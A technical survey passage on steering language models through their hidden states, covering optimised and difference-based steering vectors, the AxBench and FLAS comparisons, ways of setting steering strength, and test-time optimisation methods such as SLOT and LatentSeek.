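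*How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026) optimises one vector per layer, all together, to reduce a frozen speech recogniser's errors on a chosen group of speakers. The vectors start at zero and get 500 updates, each based on three minutes of speech. The program measures the error rate on separate recordings every 33 updates and keeps the vectors with the lowest rate. The vectors converged quickly, probably because there are few numbers to learn. The learning rate was 50 times higher for HuBERT than for wav2vec 2.0, because HuBERT's activations are larger and small vectors had no effect on them.

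### A vector that reproduces one sentence

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) trained each vector on a single sentence to test whether it could make a frozen model write that sentence word for word. They used the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and hidden states of 768 components. For each sentence, they started from a random vector and updated it up to 500 times to maximise the sentence's log-probability. They then gave GPT-2 only a start marker and the vector, and took the most probable token at each step.

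The test used 64 sentences each from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. The measure was BLEU-4, which compares runs of up to four words and gives 100 for a perfect match. The table shows the scores with the vector added at every position, and layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

| Where the vector was added | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 34.0 |
| Layer 0, after attention | 33.3 |
| Layer 0, after the feed-forward network | 97.7 |
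| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward network | 100.0 |
| Layer 11, after attention | 86.0 |
| Layer 11, after the feed-forward network | 6.3 |
| Just before the unembedding matrix | 6.7 |

Subramani and colleagues attribute the failure at the end of the network to how little computation remains after that point. The formulas for the last layer show that adding the same $v$ at every position adds the same bias $Wv$ to the logits each time. This bias can favour the words of the sentence but can't put them in order. When $v$ is added in the middle of the network, later layers can combine it with the words written so far, so the same vector can favour a different word at each step.

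Adding the vector at only the first position worked nearly as well, with a score of 99.8 at layer 6. The vector then affects all later words through the key-value cache and the words already written.

For 63 of the 64 book sentences, all eight random starting points led to different vectors that reproduced the sentence perfectly. The average of the eight vectors also worked, with a BLEU score of 99.4. This suggests that each sentence has a region of suitable vectors rather than a few isolated ones.

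Subramani and colleagues calculate that a vector of 768 numbers takes 1,536 bytes at 16-bit precision, while 128 words of text take about 900, so a vector has enough room to store a sentence word for word. To check whether the vectors were doing only that, they repeated the test with shuffled sentences and with random tokens. Recovery was worse for shuffled sentences and worst for random tokens, so the vectors must rely partly on what GPT-2 has learned about English. Recovery was also worse with shorter vectors, which a fixed random matrix expanded to full size. The score was 83.3 with 384 numbers and 43.4 with 192.

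#### Changing the sentiment of a sentence

These vectors reproduce particular sentences, so they are of little use for steering new text. But the differences between them can be reused. Subramani and colleagues found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, averaged each group, and added the difference to the vector of another review:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \lambda\,(\bar z_{\text{target}} - \bar z_{\text{source}})$$

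GPT-2 left "the desserts were very bland" unchanged with $\lambda$ at 0.5 or 1, but changed it to "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5. When steered from positive to negative sentiment, "the taste is excellent!" became a repetitive string about bitterness at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. Larger values of $\lambda$ often led to repetition. Some edits also changed more than the sentiment, such as one that turned praise for fresh food into a remark about when the food was produced.

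When scored by a sentiment classifier, the method did about as well as several autoencoders (networks trained to compress and rebuild sentences), but much worse than methods based on machine translation. Ten labelled reviews per group were enough for the vector arithmetic to give competitive results. But each new review needs its own optimisation before it can be edited, so only the sentiment vector is reusable.

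Some points in this space don't correspond to sentences. Subramani and colleagues drew 24 random vectors from a distribution with the same mean and variance in each component as 4,000 real steering vectors. Five produced complete sentences, and the others produced single words or fragments.

### Taking a difference of activations instead

One can also get a steering vector without any gradients. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, introduced Activation Addition, which runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one set of hidden states from the other:

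$$v = h^{(\ell)}(\text{"Love"}) - h^{(\ell)}(\text{"Hate"})$$

The program multiplies $v$ by a coefficient, usually below 15, and adds it to the hidden states of a new prompt. After the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful". Computing $v$ takes two forward runs, while optimising a vector takes hundreds of forward and backward runs.

Turner and colleagues also built a wedding vector for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered texts contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. Steering worked less well for other topics. With single-word vectors and a coefficient of 2, GPT-3.5 judged texts to be on topic 5 to 20 percentage points more often, though the vector for "art" didn't raise the rate by even 5 points.

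The difference shows how the model's hidden states vary between two kinds of text, but not how the layers above respond. Like a probe's direction, it may therefore be at a large angle to the direction that changes the output most. An optimised vector reflects how those layers respond, but it can also overfit to quirks of its few training examples.

#### How many examples an average needs

CAA averages many such differences to reduce the noise from any one pair. If the true difference is $v$ and the individual differences have a total variance of $\sigma^2$, the average $\hat v$ of $n$ independent pairs satisfies

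$$\mathbb E\, \lVert \hat v \rVert^2 = \lVert v \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose $v$ has length 1 and $\sigma^2 = 30$. With 10 pairs, $\hat v$ typically has length 2 and is mostly noise, so its cosine similarity to $v$ is only about 0.5. With 300 pairs, its length is about 1.05 and the similarity is 0.95.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured how similar steering vectors from different numbers of pairs were on 36 datasets. For most datasets, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to a vector from 500 pairs. The smaller samples were drawn from the same 500 pairs, so the similarity is somewhat higher than it would be with new data. A vector that changes little with sample size can still steer poorly.

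The formula may also help explain a result in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025). For a "vegan" persona, vectors from small datasets worked best with low coefficients, while vectors from larger datasets kept improving as the coefficient rose. The raw difference vectors became shorter as the dataset grew, so the same coefficient gave a smaller step, and less of that step was noise.

#### Which hidden states to average

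In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared places to take the hidden states from. They steered three chat models towards behaviours such as filling answers with emojis or mentioning cats or coffee. A generation counted as a success if a judge model classified it as both showing the behaviour and still readable.

The success rate was only 19.8% for an average over finished answers that showed the behaviour. The last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, before any answer, gave 47.6%. An average over both prompt and answer gave 42.6%, and was slightly better than the last prompt token on Qwen2.5-7B. Ye and colleagues tried many layers and strengths for each source and reported the best result, so these rates are what each source can achieve with tuning.

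They conclude that the most useful hidden states come just before the model produces the behaviour. They also tested prompts that combined an instruction and example dialogues with an answer that broke off at that point, such as "Before bed, I like to settle down with my" for a vector about dogs. The last token of these prompts gave the best results on all three models. Optimised vectors don't depend on the choice of hidden states in the same way, because their loss directly measures the probability of the desired next words.

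### AxBench

Most of these studies use their own behaviours and measures, which makes the methods hard to compare. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested many of them on the same 500 concepts per layer, using two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models. The concepts range widely, and many are narrow, such as terms or formats that appear in a text. For each one, a method gets 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. The steered model then answers ordinary instructions, and GPT-4o-mini rates each answer from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it includes the concept ($C$), whether it relates to the instruction ($I$) and whether it is fluent ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean

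$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

and is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. A method therefore can't make up for gibberish by mentioning the concept more often.

The table shows average scores for interventions at layer 20. For steering vectors, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and tested it on five others.

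| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Linear probe | 0.091 | 0.108 |
| Optimised vector | 0.001 | 0.024 |

Prompting, which here meant adding an instruction that GPT-4o-mini wrote for each concept, beat every method that adds a vector, and by a wider margin on the larger model. On the smaller model, LoReFT nearly matched prompting. LoReFT keeps the original weights but trains a small function that edits the hidden states, so the edit depends on the text.

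Given one text with a concept and one without, the linear probe and the difference of averages would each identify the text with the concept about 94% of the time. But the difference of averages scored two to three times as high for steering, so accurate detection doesn't guarantee good steering.

#### Why the optimised vector came last

The optimised vector in the table minimises the loss given at the start of this section, yet it scored almost zero. Unlike the vectors in the GPT-2 experiment, it has to work for new instructions instead of reproducing a known sentence. But that difference can't fully explain the low score, because LoReFT was trained on the same kind of loss and did far better.

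The way AxBench sets the steering strength may partly explain the poor result. It multiplies each vector $w$ by a chosen factor and by the largest detection score, $w \cdot h$, found in a set of texts. Other methods use vectors of length 1, but Wu and colleagues left this one at its trained length because it was hard to steer with at length 1. If $w$ doubles in length, its detection score doubles, so the perturbation becomes four times as long. Training used $w$ itself, with no multiplier, and the test may never have used a similar strength. AxBench's result is therefore weak evidence against optimised vectors in general.

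ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, also learns a single vector by gradient descent, but it learns to detect the concept at the same time. During training, it computes a score for each position,

$$a_i = \max(0,\ w \cdot h_i)$$

averages the $k$ largest scores in the text, and adds $w$ times that average to every hidden state. A penalty on the remaining scores encourages the vector to respond at only a few positions. The vector has length 1, and its strength in training comes from detection scores, as it does in the test. This may be why it steers so much better than the plain optimised vector.

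One can also train an intervention on preferences, to make a desired answer more probable relative to another, much as the margin does for single tokens. For RePS, a method trained this way, Jin and colleagues list scores of 0.606 on the smaller model and 0.892 on the larger. The second score is well above LoReFT's 0.777 but below prompting.

#### A challenge to the sparse autoencoder result

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions in a large set. Using one of these directions as a steering vector requires knowing what it represents. AxBench relied on automatic labels for this, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels account for at least part of the low scores.

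In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up by selecting and labelling the directions with their own supervised procedure. Sparse autoencoders then scored nearly as high as LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model with few extra weights. AxBench gives LoRA an average of 0.615, so their result changes the ranking of the steering methods, but prompting still scores higher.

### FLAS

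FLAS, the method of Jin and colleagues that moves hidden states along a learned path, was designed to close this gap. For a concept description $c$, it divides a total path time $T$ into $N$ steps of length $s = T/N$. Starting from $t = 0$, each step recomputes the movement and updates both the hidden state and the time:

$$h \leftarrow h + s\, v_\theta(h, t, c), \qquad t \leftarrow t + s$$

In FLAS, $v_\theta$ is a small transformer block that takes the hidden states and the description as input. If it always returned the same vector $v$, the result would be $h + Tv$, an ordinary steering vector with strength $T$. Gradient descent trains the block on the same language-modelling loss as before, plus a penalty for making the movements for different concepts too similar. Training used about 16,000 concepts and varied $T$ at random between 0.5 and 2 so that a user can later adjust the strength.

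After training, FLAS can steer towards a new concept from its description alone, without further optimisation. Jin and colleagues tested this on 100 concepts held out of training, using $T = 2$ and three steps for each. HyperSteer, the other learned method in the comparison, uses a much larger network to produce one vector from each description.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
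| Prompting | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |

FLAS leads prompting by a large margin on the smaller model but by only 0.022 on the larger one, which is less than the uncertainty from the choice of concepts. When Jin and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 concepts from a pool of 500, the smaller model's average varied by up to 0.038 either way in 95% of draws. They also copied the prompting scores from earlier papers. AxBench has not published its list of held-out concepts, so prompting and FLAS were probably tested on different ones. For the larger model, the results therefore support a tie on new concepts more than a win. The lead was clearer on concepts used to train FLAS, where it scored 1.185 and prompting scored 1.075.

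On the smaller model, FLAS scored 0.837 with one step and 0.970 with two, and using more than three brought no clear improvement. The single-step version already beat the copied prompting score, so adapting the movement to the hidden state and the concept helps even without a curved path. FLAS overtook prompting only once the number of training concepts reached somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500.

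None of the score's three ratings measures whether an answer is true, as one of Jin and colleagues' examples illustrates. The concept was "numerical references or identifiers", and the instruction was to explain why city dwellers can't see the stars. The steered answer gave light pollution as the cause but added odd statistics, including a count of 181,000 artificial lights that it credited to a US government agency. It scored 1.2, while the prompted answer scored 0 because it left out the numbers.

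FLAS also requires more computation than adding a fixed vector, which has almost no effect on speed. For the smaller model, FLAS has 98 million trained weights and takes 52% longer per generated token. For the larger model, it takes 39% longer.

### Setting the strength

A fixed vector needs a coefficient $\alpha$, usually chosen by trying several values and picking the best. Scaling the perturbation to the length of each hidden state helps, as in power steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this so that the same setting is comparable across layers and models.

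#### Angle and length

Even with this correction, one coefficient controls two things at once. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate them. Let $\hat v$ be the steering vector scaled to length 1, $r$ the length of $h$, and $c$ the cosine similarity between $h$ and $\hat v$. Adding $\alpha \hat v$ changes the part of $h$ along that direction from $rc$ to $rc + \alpha$ and leaves the perpendicular part alone. The new cosine similarity is

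$$\gamma = \frac{rc + \alpha}{\sqrt{(rc + \alpha)^2 + r^2(1 - c^2)}}$$

and the square root is the new length. Take two hidden states at right angles to the steering direction, with lengths of 10 and 20. Adding a vector of length 10 raises the first one's cosine from 0 to 0.71 and the second one's to only 0.45. It also lengthens them by 41% and 12%.

To give every token the same cosine $\gamma$, one can solve for the coefficient:

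$$\alpha = r\left(\gamma\, \sqrt{\frac{1 - c^2}{1 - \gamma^2}} - c\right)$$

Another option is to rotate $h$ towards the steering direction and keep its length at $r$. Aparin and Gaintseva also tested a version that rotates $h$ and then multiplies its length by a number $\beta$ between 0.9 and 1.2. They used seven models, on tasks involving sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness.

They found that the angle carries nearly all the information about the concept. Probes worked about as well on hidden states scaled to length 1 as on the originals, while probes given only the length did little better than guessing. But the length affected fluency. At $\gamma = 0.7$, $\beta = 1.2$ always gave the lowest perplexity, up to 1.8 times lower than other settings, and it hardly changed the effect on the task. Since 1.2 was the largest value they tried, the best value may be higher.

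Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more capacity for information unrelated to the concept. However, each later layer normalises its input, so the input's overall length doesn't affect that layer's output. Length can still matter when later layers add their outputs to the residual stream. Rotating a hidden state from $c = 0$ to $\gamma = 0.7$ at constant length shrinks its perpendicular part by 29%, so the later layers' outputs become larger relative to the original content. With $\beta = 1.2$, the perpendicular part shrinks by only 14%, and simple addition doesn't shrink it.

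Methods that rotate hidden states take an angle as their setting, while methods that add vectors take a coefficient. Comparing methods at arbitrary settings can favor one only because it steers harder, so *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) compares its rotation methods at equal angles.

#### In-Distribution Steering

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, choose the coefficient separately for each token. They steer as far as possible without moving the hidden state outside the region where hidden states normally lie when the model shows the desired behaviour.

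To define that region, they collect hidden states from prompts with the behaviour and reduce them to the main directions in which they vary. They then measure distance in units of the normal spread along each direction, which is called the Mahalanobis distance. The region's limit $\varepsilon$ is the distance that 95% of the collected states stay within. Let $u$ be the position of the current hidden state relative to the region's centre, and $m$ the steering vector, both in these units. The coefficient is the largest $\alpha$ for which

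$$\lVert u + \alpha m \rVert^2 \le \varepsilon^2$$

This is a quadratic inequality, so there is an exact formula:

$$\alpha = \frac{-u \cdot m + \sqrt{(u \cdot m)^2 - \lVert m \rVert^2\,(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \varepsilon^2)}}{\lVert m \rVert^2}$$

For example, if $u = (-5, 1)$, $m = (1, 0)$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, then $\alpha = 6.73$, which takes the hidden state through the region to its far edge. If $u = (-5, 3)$, the path misses the region and the square root isn't real, so the method uses $\alpha = 5$, which brings the hidden state as close to the region as possible. A state already past the far edge gets a negative coefficient and moves back.

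In-Distribution Steering steers only at layers where the vector separates the two kinds of prompt well. Vogels and colleagues compared it with CAA at fixed coefficients of 1 and 1.5, using six models and three sets of open-ended questions. Averaged over the models, it corrected a net 55% of the answers that lacked the desired behaviour, compared with 32% and 27% for CAA at the two coefficients. Its average perplexity was slightly higher, at 4.7 compared with 4.3 and 4.6.

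MERA, another adaptive method in the comparison, takes the smallest step that raises the hidden state's projection onto the steering vector to a threshold, much like the smallest step for a linear probe. On one set of questions, the steered text often became incoherent, with perplexities as high as 27.5. Adapting the strength to each token is therefore not enough to keep text fluent.

The comparison with fixed coefficients was not entirely fair. On Gemma 2 2B, the average coefficient over all layers and tokens was 1.5 to 4 times as large for In-Distribution Steering as for CAA with a coefficient of 1. Some of In-Distribution Steering's advantage may therefore come from steering more strongly, or at more layers, rather than from choosing the strength for each token. Raising CAA's coefficient to 1.5 lowered its average success, so a larger coefficient alone probably wouldn't make it match In-Distribution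 Steering. A fairer test would use a fixed coefficient tuned for each model and applied at the same layers.

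## Choosing a direction when the correct answer is unknown

Computing a gradient step toward the correct answer requires knowing which answer is correct. Giulianelli and colleagues supplied the correct answer as a label when they corrected their LSTM, but someone who asks a model a new question has no label. Experiments that use the label can show that some change to the hidden state corrects the answer, but not that anyone could have found that change without already knowing the answer.

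The model's own probabilities don't solve the problem. At the last layer, the gradient of a token's log-probability is $w_y - \bar w$. If $y$ is unknown, one could average this gradient over all tokens, weighting each by its current probability, but the result is always zero:

$$\sum_y p_y\,(w_y - \bar w) = \bar w - \bar w = 0$$

For example, if "is" has a probability of 0.6 and "are" has 0.4, the gradient for "are" is $0.6\,(w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}})$ and the gradient for "is" is $0.4\,(w_{\text{is}} - w_{\text{are}})$. Multiplying each gradient by its word's probability gives $0.24\,(w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}})$ and $0.24\,(w_{\text{is}} - w_{\text{are}})$, which sum to zero.

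To get a direction, one has to score some outcomes higher than others. If $R(y)$ is the score of token $y$, the gradient of the expected score is

$$\nabla \sum_y p_y R(y) = \sum_y p_y R(y)\,(w_y - \bar w)$$

If the correct token scores 1 and every other token scores 0, the gradient of the expected score is the gradient of the correct token's probability. Since the correct token is unknown, the methods in this section use a substitute score that can be computed without it. They help only to the extent that the substitute agrees with correctness.

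The methods also differ in how they obtain the gradient. If the score is a smooth function of the hidden state, backpropagation gives the exact gradient. If the score depends on a finished text, backpropagation can't pass through the choice of words, so the method has to estimate the gradient from answers the model has written.

### A classifier for step-by-step reasoning

Models often solve more problems when they write out the intermediate steps, but a base model, trained only to predict text, may answer straight away. In *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, Wang, Ma and Xu (2026) use a classifier's gradient to make base models reason in steps. They had a GPT-4 model sort answers written by Mistral 7B into those with and without such reasoning, then trained a small nonlinear classifier $f$ at each layer to tell the two groups apart from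 the hidden states.

If $h_0$ is the original hidden state, the method looks for the $h$ that maximises

$$\log f(h) - \lambda\, d(h, h_0), \qquad d(h, h_0) = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert h - h_0 \rVert^2$$

The first term favours hidden states that look like reasoning, and the second keeps them near the original state $h_0$. This objective follows from Bayes' rule if we assume that plausible hidden states have a Gaussian distribution around $h_0$. The program follows the exact gradient of the objective and adds random noise to get past local maxima. It changes a hidden state only if the classifier gives it a probability below 0.5, and stops when the probability passes 0.9 or after 200 updates. It edits the half of the layers where the classifiers were most accurate.

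In one example, 16 people are invited to a party, the host needs 0.75 gift bags per guest, and each bag costs $2. Mistral 7B answered "$12", giving the number of bags rather than their cost. With the optimised hidden states, it calculated that the host needs 12 bags and then that they cost $24.

Wang and colleagues tested four base models on eight sets of questions about maths, common sense and logic. They compared the method with five simpler edits, three of which add a fixed steering vector. The table gives accuracy on two sets of maths problems, including results for the best of the five simpler edits in each case.

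| Model and problems | Unmodified | Best simpler edit | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 11.3% | 15.9% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 7B, GSM8K | 21.6% | 26.8% | 28.8% |
| Qwen1.5 4B, GSM8K | 49.3% | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| Phi-1.5, GSM8K | 5.7% | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| Mistral 7B, MultiArith | 15.6% | 20.9% | 23.3% |
| Gemma 7B, MultiArith | 30.6% | 40.6% | 45.1% |
| Qwen1.5 4B, MultiArith | 89.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
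| Phi-1.5, MultiArith | 7.8% | 14.6% | 16.7% |

The optimised states gave the highest accuracy in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and question set, though often by less than a percentage point. The gains were smaller outside maths. On questions about whether a coin ends up heads, all four models stayed between 48% and 56%, close to guessing.

The constraint meant to keep $h$ near $h_0$ probably contributed little to these results. The main experiments used $\lambda = 0.01$, and the classifier's score and the distance moved were nearly the same for every $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1. Values above 0.01 made the language worse, although a stronger pull towards the original state should improve it. The rule that stops the updates at 0.9 may have done more to limit the damage to the language.

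The classifier detects whether an answer looks like reasoning, not whether it is correct. On GSM8K, raising the stopping threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased Mistral's accuracy from 13.6% to 18.2%. Raising it to 0.99 added only 0.2 points and made the text slightly less fluent. Even when the hidden states met the 0.9 threshold, most of the answers contained little reasoning, and GPT-4o gave the written reasoning an average score of just 0.25 out of 1.

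The optimisation is also slow. The 2025 preprint of the paper reports 0.04 seconds per token for ordinary generation with Mistral 7B and another 0.33 seconds for optimising the hidden states. Answers grew from 16 to 68 tokens on average. If every token needed optimising, a 68-token answer would take about 26 seconds, roughly nine times as long as with the unmodified model.

One could therefore sample nine answers and keep the one that the classifier scores highest. Wang and colleagues had already collected varied answers for their training data by starting from ten different first tokens, and some of those answers contained step-by-step reasoning. But they did not compare their method with sampling or with a prompt that asks for the steps. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes a method, LTO, that uses a classifier of hidden states to discard reasoning that looks incorrect.

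### A value function over hidden states

A classifier of reasoning judges the current hidden state. A value function instead predicts how good the finished response will be:

$$V(h_t) \approx \mathbb E\,[\,r(\text{response}) \mid h_t\,]$$

Here $r$ is usually the score from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. Kong and colleagues used a value function $V$ in their 2024 method, RE-Control. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) explains that RE-Control adds a vector $u_t$ to the last hidden state before each token and adjusts $u_t$ by gradient ascent on $V$. Training $V$ takes a large collection of hidden states, responses and rewards, for which Kong and colleagues used 349,000 prompts.

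Unlike the reward model, which needs the whole response, the value function takes only the current hidden state as input, so its exact gradient can be computed before the model generates another token. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), a successor, describes the value function as a network with two hidden layers of 4,096 units. One forward and backward pass through this network takes about 67 million multiplications, less than 1% of what an 8-billion-weight model needs for one token.

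*Pref-CTRL* keeps RE-Control's editing procedure but trains the value function differently. RE-Control trains it to predict the reward of each response. *Pref-CTRL* also uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, with a margin loss that separates their hidden states and a regularisation term.

Both methods edit the last layer, where a high predicted value can be misleading. In the training data, a hidden state with a high predicted value normally comes from a promising text. The edit makes the current state resemble such a state, but it can increase the expected reward only by changing which token comes next. $V(h_t + u_t)$ can therefore rise a lot even if the expected reward hardly changes.

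Some newer methods avoid learning a value function. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* tries random perturbations of the last hidden state and gives more weight to those whose responses earn high rewards, but it requires generating and scoring many responses. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) criticises RE-Control's token-by-token editing and instead uses Langevin sampling, which repeatedly moves towards higher-scoring responses while adding some random noise.

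### The model's loss on the prompt

SLOT, which adds one vector $\delta$ to the last hidden state at every position, needs neither a classifier nor a reward. It chooses $\delta$ to make the prompt itself more probable, on the assumption that a model that predicts a question better will also answer it better. The prompt is known, so this loss has an exact gradient. Starting from $\delta = 0$, the first step is in the direction

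$$-\nabla_\delta \mathcal L = \sum_i \left(w_{x_{i+1}} - \bar w_i\right)$$

where $x_{i+1}$ is the token that follows position $i$ in the prompt and $\bar w_i$ is the average row that the model predicted there. The step favours tokens that appear in the prompt more often than the model expected, and it disfavours tokens that the model expected but that did not appear. SLOT then keeps the same $\delta$ while the model writes its answer.

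On GSM8K, the tokens whose scores SLOT raised most included "reasoning" and "think", probably because the prompt asked for reasoning in a set format. SLOT lowered the score of the end-of-text token most, and its developers suggest that this encourages the model to reason for longer. Some of the benefit may also come from following the format more often, since SLOT raised the share of correctly formatted answers as well as accuracy, which rose from 57.5% to 66.2% with Qwen2.5-7B.

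Tests of 12 models on three harder sets of questions showed average gains of 6.4 percentage points on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), 2.9 points on graduate-level science questions and 0.5 points on MATH-500. AIME has only 30 questions, so 6.4 points is about two questions. On MATH-500, accuracy fell for three models and did not change for one.

Fitting the prompt more closely doesn't reliably improve the answers. A DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights got 26.7% on AIME without SLOT. With the standard learning rate, one to five steps gave 33.3%, 30.0%, 26.7%, 30.0% and 23.3%. A higher learning rate gave 40% after four or five steps. Choosing between these settings requires knowing the correct answers to some questions, so tuning can use labels even when the method doesn't.

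SLOT's main advantage is that it adds little computation. It runs the full model on the prompt once, stores the last-layer states and repeats only the multiplication by $W$. Five steps increased the total time for 30 GSM8K questions by 7.9%, whereas generating a second answer to each would roughly double it. The experiments include no comparison with extra sampling, but SLOT takes so little time that one could use both.

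### Confidence

Another substitute is the model's confidence, on the assumption that it tends to be higher for correct answers. A common measure is entropy, which is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability. The gradient that lowers it is

$$\nabla \sum_y p_y \log p_y = \sum_y p_y \log p_y\,(w_y - \bar w)$$

A step that lowers the prediction's entropy follows the expected-score formula with $R(y) = \log p_y$, so each token's score depends on how probable it already is. With only two options, such a step at the last layer always raises the probability of the more likely one. If "is" has a probability of 0.6 and "are" is correct, the step makes the error worse by making "is" more probable.

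Confidence can be more useful before the model has settled on an answer. *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say* (2026) optimises latent tokens that a model uses to reason about pictures, and rewards them when the model's predictions become more confident from one latent token to the next. The paper argues that because the model's weights are fixed, a gain in confidence must come from information in the latent tokens. Measuring confidence at these tokens also means the model doesn't have to write a full answer at every optimisation step. But the paper acknowledges that the method can turn a hesitant correct answer into a confident wrong one.

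*The Latent Space* describes another such method, LTPO, which optimises latent thought vectors with a reward based on confidence. LTPO estimates the direction by policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning that also works when the reward has no derivative.

Confidence can also help to choose between sampled answers. In *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that confidence tends to rise over the course of correct answers and to rise less, or fall, in incorrect ones. They use this pattern to weight votes between several answers and report better accuracy on competition maths with four families of models. Their method relies on confidence in answers that the model wrote without interference. Optimising the hidden state for confidence can raise confidence without improving the answer, which would weaken the link between confidence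 and correctness.

### The model's assessment of its own answer

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seek in the Dark*, have the model check its own finished answers. Their method, LatentSeek, has four steps:

1. The model writes an answer, and the program keeps the last-layer hidden states for the opening part, typically the first 20% of the tokens.
2. The same model checks the answer for correctness, calculation errors, misunderstandings and completeness. The program turns the results into a reward $R$ between −1 and 0.
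3. If the reward is below a threshold, the program changes the stored hidden states, reads new opening tokens from them and lets the model write the rest.
4. It repeats the second and third steps up to ten times.

The reward comes from a written verdict on a finished text, so its exact gradient with respect to the hidden states is unavailable. LatentSeek uses a policy gradient instead. If $z_t$ is the stored state for token $x_t$, then

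$$\nabla_{z_t} \mathbb E[R] = \mathbb E\left[R\, \nabla_{z_t} \log p(x_t \mid z_t)\right]$$

The average is over answers that the model might write. In principle, one samples many answers, moves towards the tokens in those with high rewards and away from the tokens in the others. LatentSeek uses only the answer made of the most probable tokens, so its update is

$$z_t \leftarrow z_t + \eta R\,(w_{x_t} - \bar w_t)$$

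Because $R$ is never positive, the update can only move away from the tokens the model has just written. The reward affects the size of this step but not its direction. At first, even the size hardly depends on the reward, because LatentSeek uses the Adam optimiser, whose first step is about the same length for large and small gradients. The reward's main role may therefore be to determine when the updates stop.

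This would also explain the strange wording of many answers, such as a correct solution that contained the phrase "total downloads of downloads". Li and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the best reasoning for a model need not resemble human reasoning. A simpler explanation is that LatentSeek changes each opening token separately, so neighbouring words no longer fit together. The model then writes the rest of the answer in the usual way and can recover.

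#### LatentSeek and best-of-three sampling

As a baseline, Li and colleagues had each model write three answers and kept the one with the highest reward from the same checks. This used slightly more tokens than LatentSeek, which accepted most first answers and needed about one update per question. The table shows average accuracy for five models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The models had to put the final answer either in a box or in JSON, a structured format.

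| Problems and format | One answer | Best of three | LatentSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, box | 73.4% | 80.5% | 83.3% |
| GSM8K, JSON | 61.6% | 62.0% | 77.2% |
| MATH-500, box | 60.8% | 61.2% | 64.6% |
| MATH-500, JSON | 45.8% | 47.1% | 51.0% |

The largest gap, on GSM8K with JSON, depends heavily on one model. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 68.1% of the problems in the box format but only 15.3% in JSON, so the format was probably its main difficulty. LatentSeek raised the JSON result to 44.2%, while best-of-three lowered it to 6.1%. On the other four models, best-of-ten averaged 81.5%, compared with 85.4% for LatentSeek. LatentSeek therefore still did better, but by much less than the gap in the table.

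Best-of-three uses as much computation on easy questions as on hard ones. A closer comparison to LatentSeek would be a baseline that also generates a new answer only when the model rejects the previous one.

Li and colleagues tested how much the reward matters by fixing it at −1. Average accuracy on GSM8K with JSON fell from 77.2% to 63.0%, only slightly above the result for a single answer. But a reward of −1 never reaches the threshold, so this test also removed the decision about when to stop. In another test, adding random noise to the hidden states gave no improvement on average, but the noise was added only once, whereas LatentSeek could make up to ten updates and check the answer after each.

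#### When the judge is wrong

The model's assessments of its own answers were correct 83% of the time on GSM8K. Replacing these assessments with scores from a separately trained reward model for maths reduced LatentSeek's average accuracy from 77.2% to 64.8%. For two of the five models, accuracy was lower than with a single ordinary answer. Qwen2-7B, for example, fell from 65.2% to 61.2%.

When the model judged its own answers, accuracy rose quickly over the first few updates and then levelled off, which Li and colleagues attribute to errors in the model's judgments. They also tried a perfect judge that gave a reward of 0 when the final answer matched the known solution and −1 otherwise. With this judge, average accuracy rose from 80.2% to 90.2% on GSM8K and from 57.8% to 75.5% on MATH-500.

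The perfect judge uses the correct answer, which is unknown here. It stops the search when that answer appears but gives no direction before then. Ordinary sampling would also do very well with this judge. A model that solves a problem on 10% of independent attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 44 attempts.

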